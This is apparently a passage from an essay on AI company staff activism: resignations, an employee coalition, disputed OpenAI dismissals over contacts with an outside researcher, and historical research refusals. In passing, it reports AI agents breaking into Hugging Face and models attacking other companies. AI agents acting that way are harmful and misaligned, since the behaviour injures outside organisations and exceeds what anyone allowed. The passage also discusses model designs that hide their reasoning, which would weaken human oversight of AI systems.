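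Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Altman had told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, Dario Amodei had published his essay calling for a slower pace, and members of Congress were calling for investigations. Support for slowing down predated the resignation. OpenAI's chief scientist had published a post that favoured voluntary slowing, and more than a thousand AI workers had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". His resignation probably had more effect on when executives spoke and how many people listened than on what the executives thought.

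Two of Coxon's senior colleagues supported his warning and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, posted that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Samuel Marks wrote that the company's senior staff were more worried than its junior staff. Neither promised to refuse any work. They took some risk by speaking, but they gave up much less than Coxon did and can still influence Anthropic from within.

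The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced that same week, tries to give people who stay a way to act. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", The Irish Times reports. Mishkin asked those who remained in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. If the coalition succeeds, staff could hold companies to their earlier promises, as Ulysses's crew did for him. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests, among other things, that organised staff demand that companies appoint, by a fixed date, the independent evaluators they promised in September. That would be a good test, because the promise is recent, several executives made it in public, and anyone could tell whether a company had missed the deadline.

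The same post relays a warning that employees who complain internally and later leak the same concern are easy to identify, so anonymous whistleblowers may prefer not to complain first. This is in tension with one of the conditions I suggested for a justified stoppage. But a stoppage is public anyway, so its organisers lose less by going to their managers first.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). All three had worked on safety or alignment and had been outspoken. Balesni had posted that he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

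Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what happened to three OpenAI researchers. Many current models write out their reasoning in steps that people can read, and the three wanted to keep that reasoning readable. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that would hide it. On 1 September, a news site reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. The company opened an investigation into the leak, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

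OpenAI suspected the three of giving secrets about the design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its investigators found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, which the company had not approved for this. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group. It denies punishing them for raising concerns. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations the three had made about outside oversight.

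The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says he was told he was fired for how he communicated with the investigators. He calls disappearing messages a basic security precaution. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem. Greenblatt denies passing any confidential information to reporters.

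Both sides agree that at least some of the three used Signal to talk to an outside researcher and that OpenAI objected. They disagree about whether secrets were shared and why the company acted. An outsider could not determine whether secrets were shared without the messages, some of which may no longer exist, and OpenAI's unpublished evidence. Even then, the company's motive would be hard to establish, because a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* claims that the accusations now seem to be false but gives no evidence. No court or independent investigator appears to have published a finding by early December.

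The three had spoken publicly, argued for a new company commitment and helped outsiders examine an accident, but none had refused to do their work. According to KJZZ, they warned that the dismissals were frightening former colleagues, and Korbak said some were now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, the dismissals may reduce what outside evaluators learn, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. OpenAI has since run a trial in which researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

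### What made action succeed

Belfield reviewed activism by AI researchers from 2013 to 2019 and credits its successes mainly to a shortage of skilled people, which made researchers hard to replace, and a shared culture, which made it easier for them to act together. Hassabis made a similar point in 2019 when he advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet". In one small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

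Both factors help explain what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when nearly all the staff wanted the same thing and the company could not have run without them. They explain less about Google. Its AI researchers were hardly easier to replace in 2026 than in 2018, yet the 2026 letters failed. Fewer people signed them, and the staff agreed less with one another. Liguori says that many of her colleagues accept the argument that the West must defend itself. Google's rivals had also become more willing to work for the Pentagon. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were among those that made similar deals, so a refusal by Google would have mattered less to the government. Belfield chose his cases as illustrations, and most of them were successes, so his review can't show how often researchers fail when they are united and hard to replace.

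In a broader study, Abdalla and a colleague searched American newspapers up to March 2025 and found 153 reported actions by workers at Google and Microsoft. Leaks to the press and quiet internal protests such as petitions each made up 22%, and lawsuits 16%. Pay, benefits and employment status were the most common cause, at 28%, while war and Palestine together accounted for 14%. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined, which may partly be because editors lost interest. Abdalla argues that successes have become rarer because companies learned to retaliate and to sign contracts they can't cancel under pressure from staff. That fits the history of Maven and Nimbus, but the newspaper counts don't establish it, since they record how often workers acted and not how often they succeeded.

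Abdalla then asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to compare 37 tactics. They rated strikes and disruptive protests among the most effective kinds of protest, and also the riskiest. They considered quitting very risky and only moderately effective, but they thought resigning in protest was much more effective than leaving quietly and hardly any riskier. These are the impressions of a handful of activists, only five of whom completed a full set of comparisons, though Coxon's case supports what they said about resigning in protest. Abdalla also thinks the movement needs a more radical wing, whose tactics might include sabotage, to make moderates look reasonable. But he admits that research on such wings is mixed, and one study he cites found that violent ones brought more repression.

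The 2023 strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors have so far won clearer limits on AI than any safety protest. As IPS Journal points out, the strikers obtained rules on how studios may use AI with their scripts, voices and likenesses. They were protecting their own livelihoods, they had established unions, and the studios could give them what they asked for.

### Whether a frontier company has had a safety stoppage

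No collective work stoppage over safety at a frontier AI company appears to have become public by early December 2026. The evidence is thin, because a team could refuse a task without outsiders hearing of it. According to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, researchers and executives were divided over whether to go on developing the most advanced models, and some researchers called for a pause in training. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training while they investigated their models' attacks on other companies, Nolan reports, but managers ordered those pauses. In September, the contracted security officers who guard buildings for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in California authorised a strike, but over unfair labour practices rather than AI safety, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026).

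| Case | What participants undertook | Whether they kept it | What they mainly appealed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 1969 | To stop research for a day | Yes, those who took part | Scientists' responsibility |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | To put off two kinds of experiment | Yes, by most accounts | Scientists' responsibility |
| Missile defence, 1985–86 | To refuse the programme's money | Unknown | Technical judgment and conscience |
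| KAIST, 2018 | To boycott the university | Yes, as far as is known, until it gave an assurance | Conscience |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Nothing, for most signers | – | Conscience |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Nothing definite, though they threatened to leave | Not tested | Loyalty and the company's mission |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | Nothing so far | – | Conscience |
| Coxon, 2026 | Nothing | – | Conscience |

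The eight cases here are ones people remember, so they are not a fair sample of all the times researchers considered refusing. Still, the 1974 moratorium shows that competition doesn't always make a voluntary pause collapse, since biologists stopped promising work for months while rivals could have carried on. The cases can't show how likely a similar pause would be among companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Nor does the lack of a stoppage show that AI researchers feel no duty to stop. Some may think they do more good by staying, and others may each be waiting for colleagues to stop first.

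The cases are most relevant to the claim that AI developers already form a profession. Davis thinks a code binds its members only if they generally act on it. In the AI cases, people mostly appealed to conscience or to a company's mission, and no one is known to have justified a refusal mainly by citing the ACM or IEEE code. An engineer at DeepMind who refuses a weapons project can point to Liguori's example, but she can't yet tell her manager that the next engineer he asks will also refuse.
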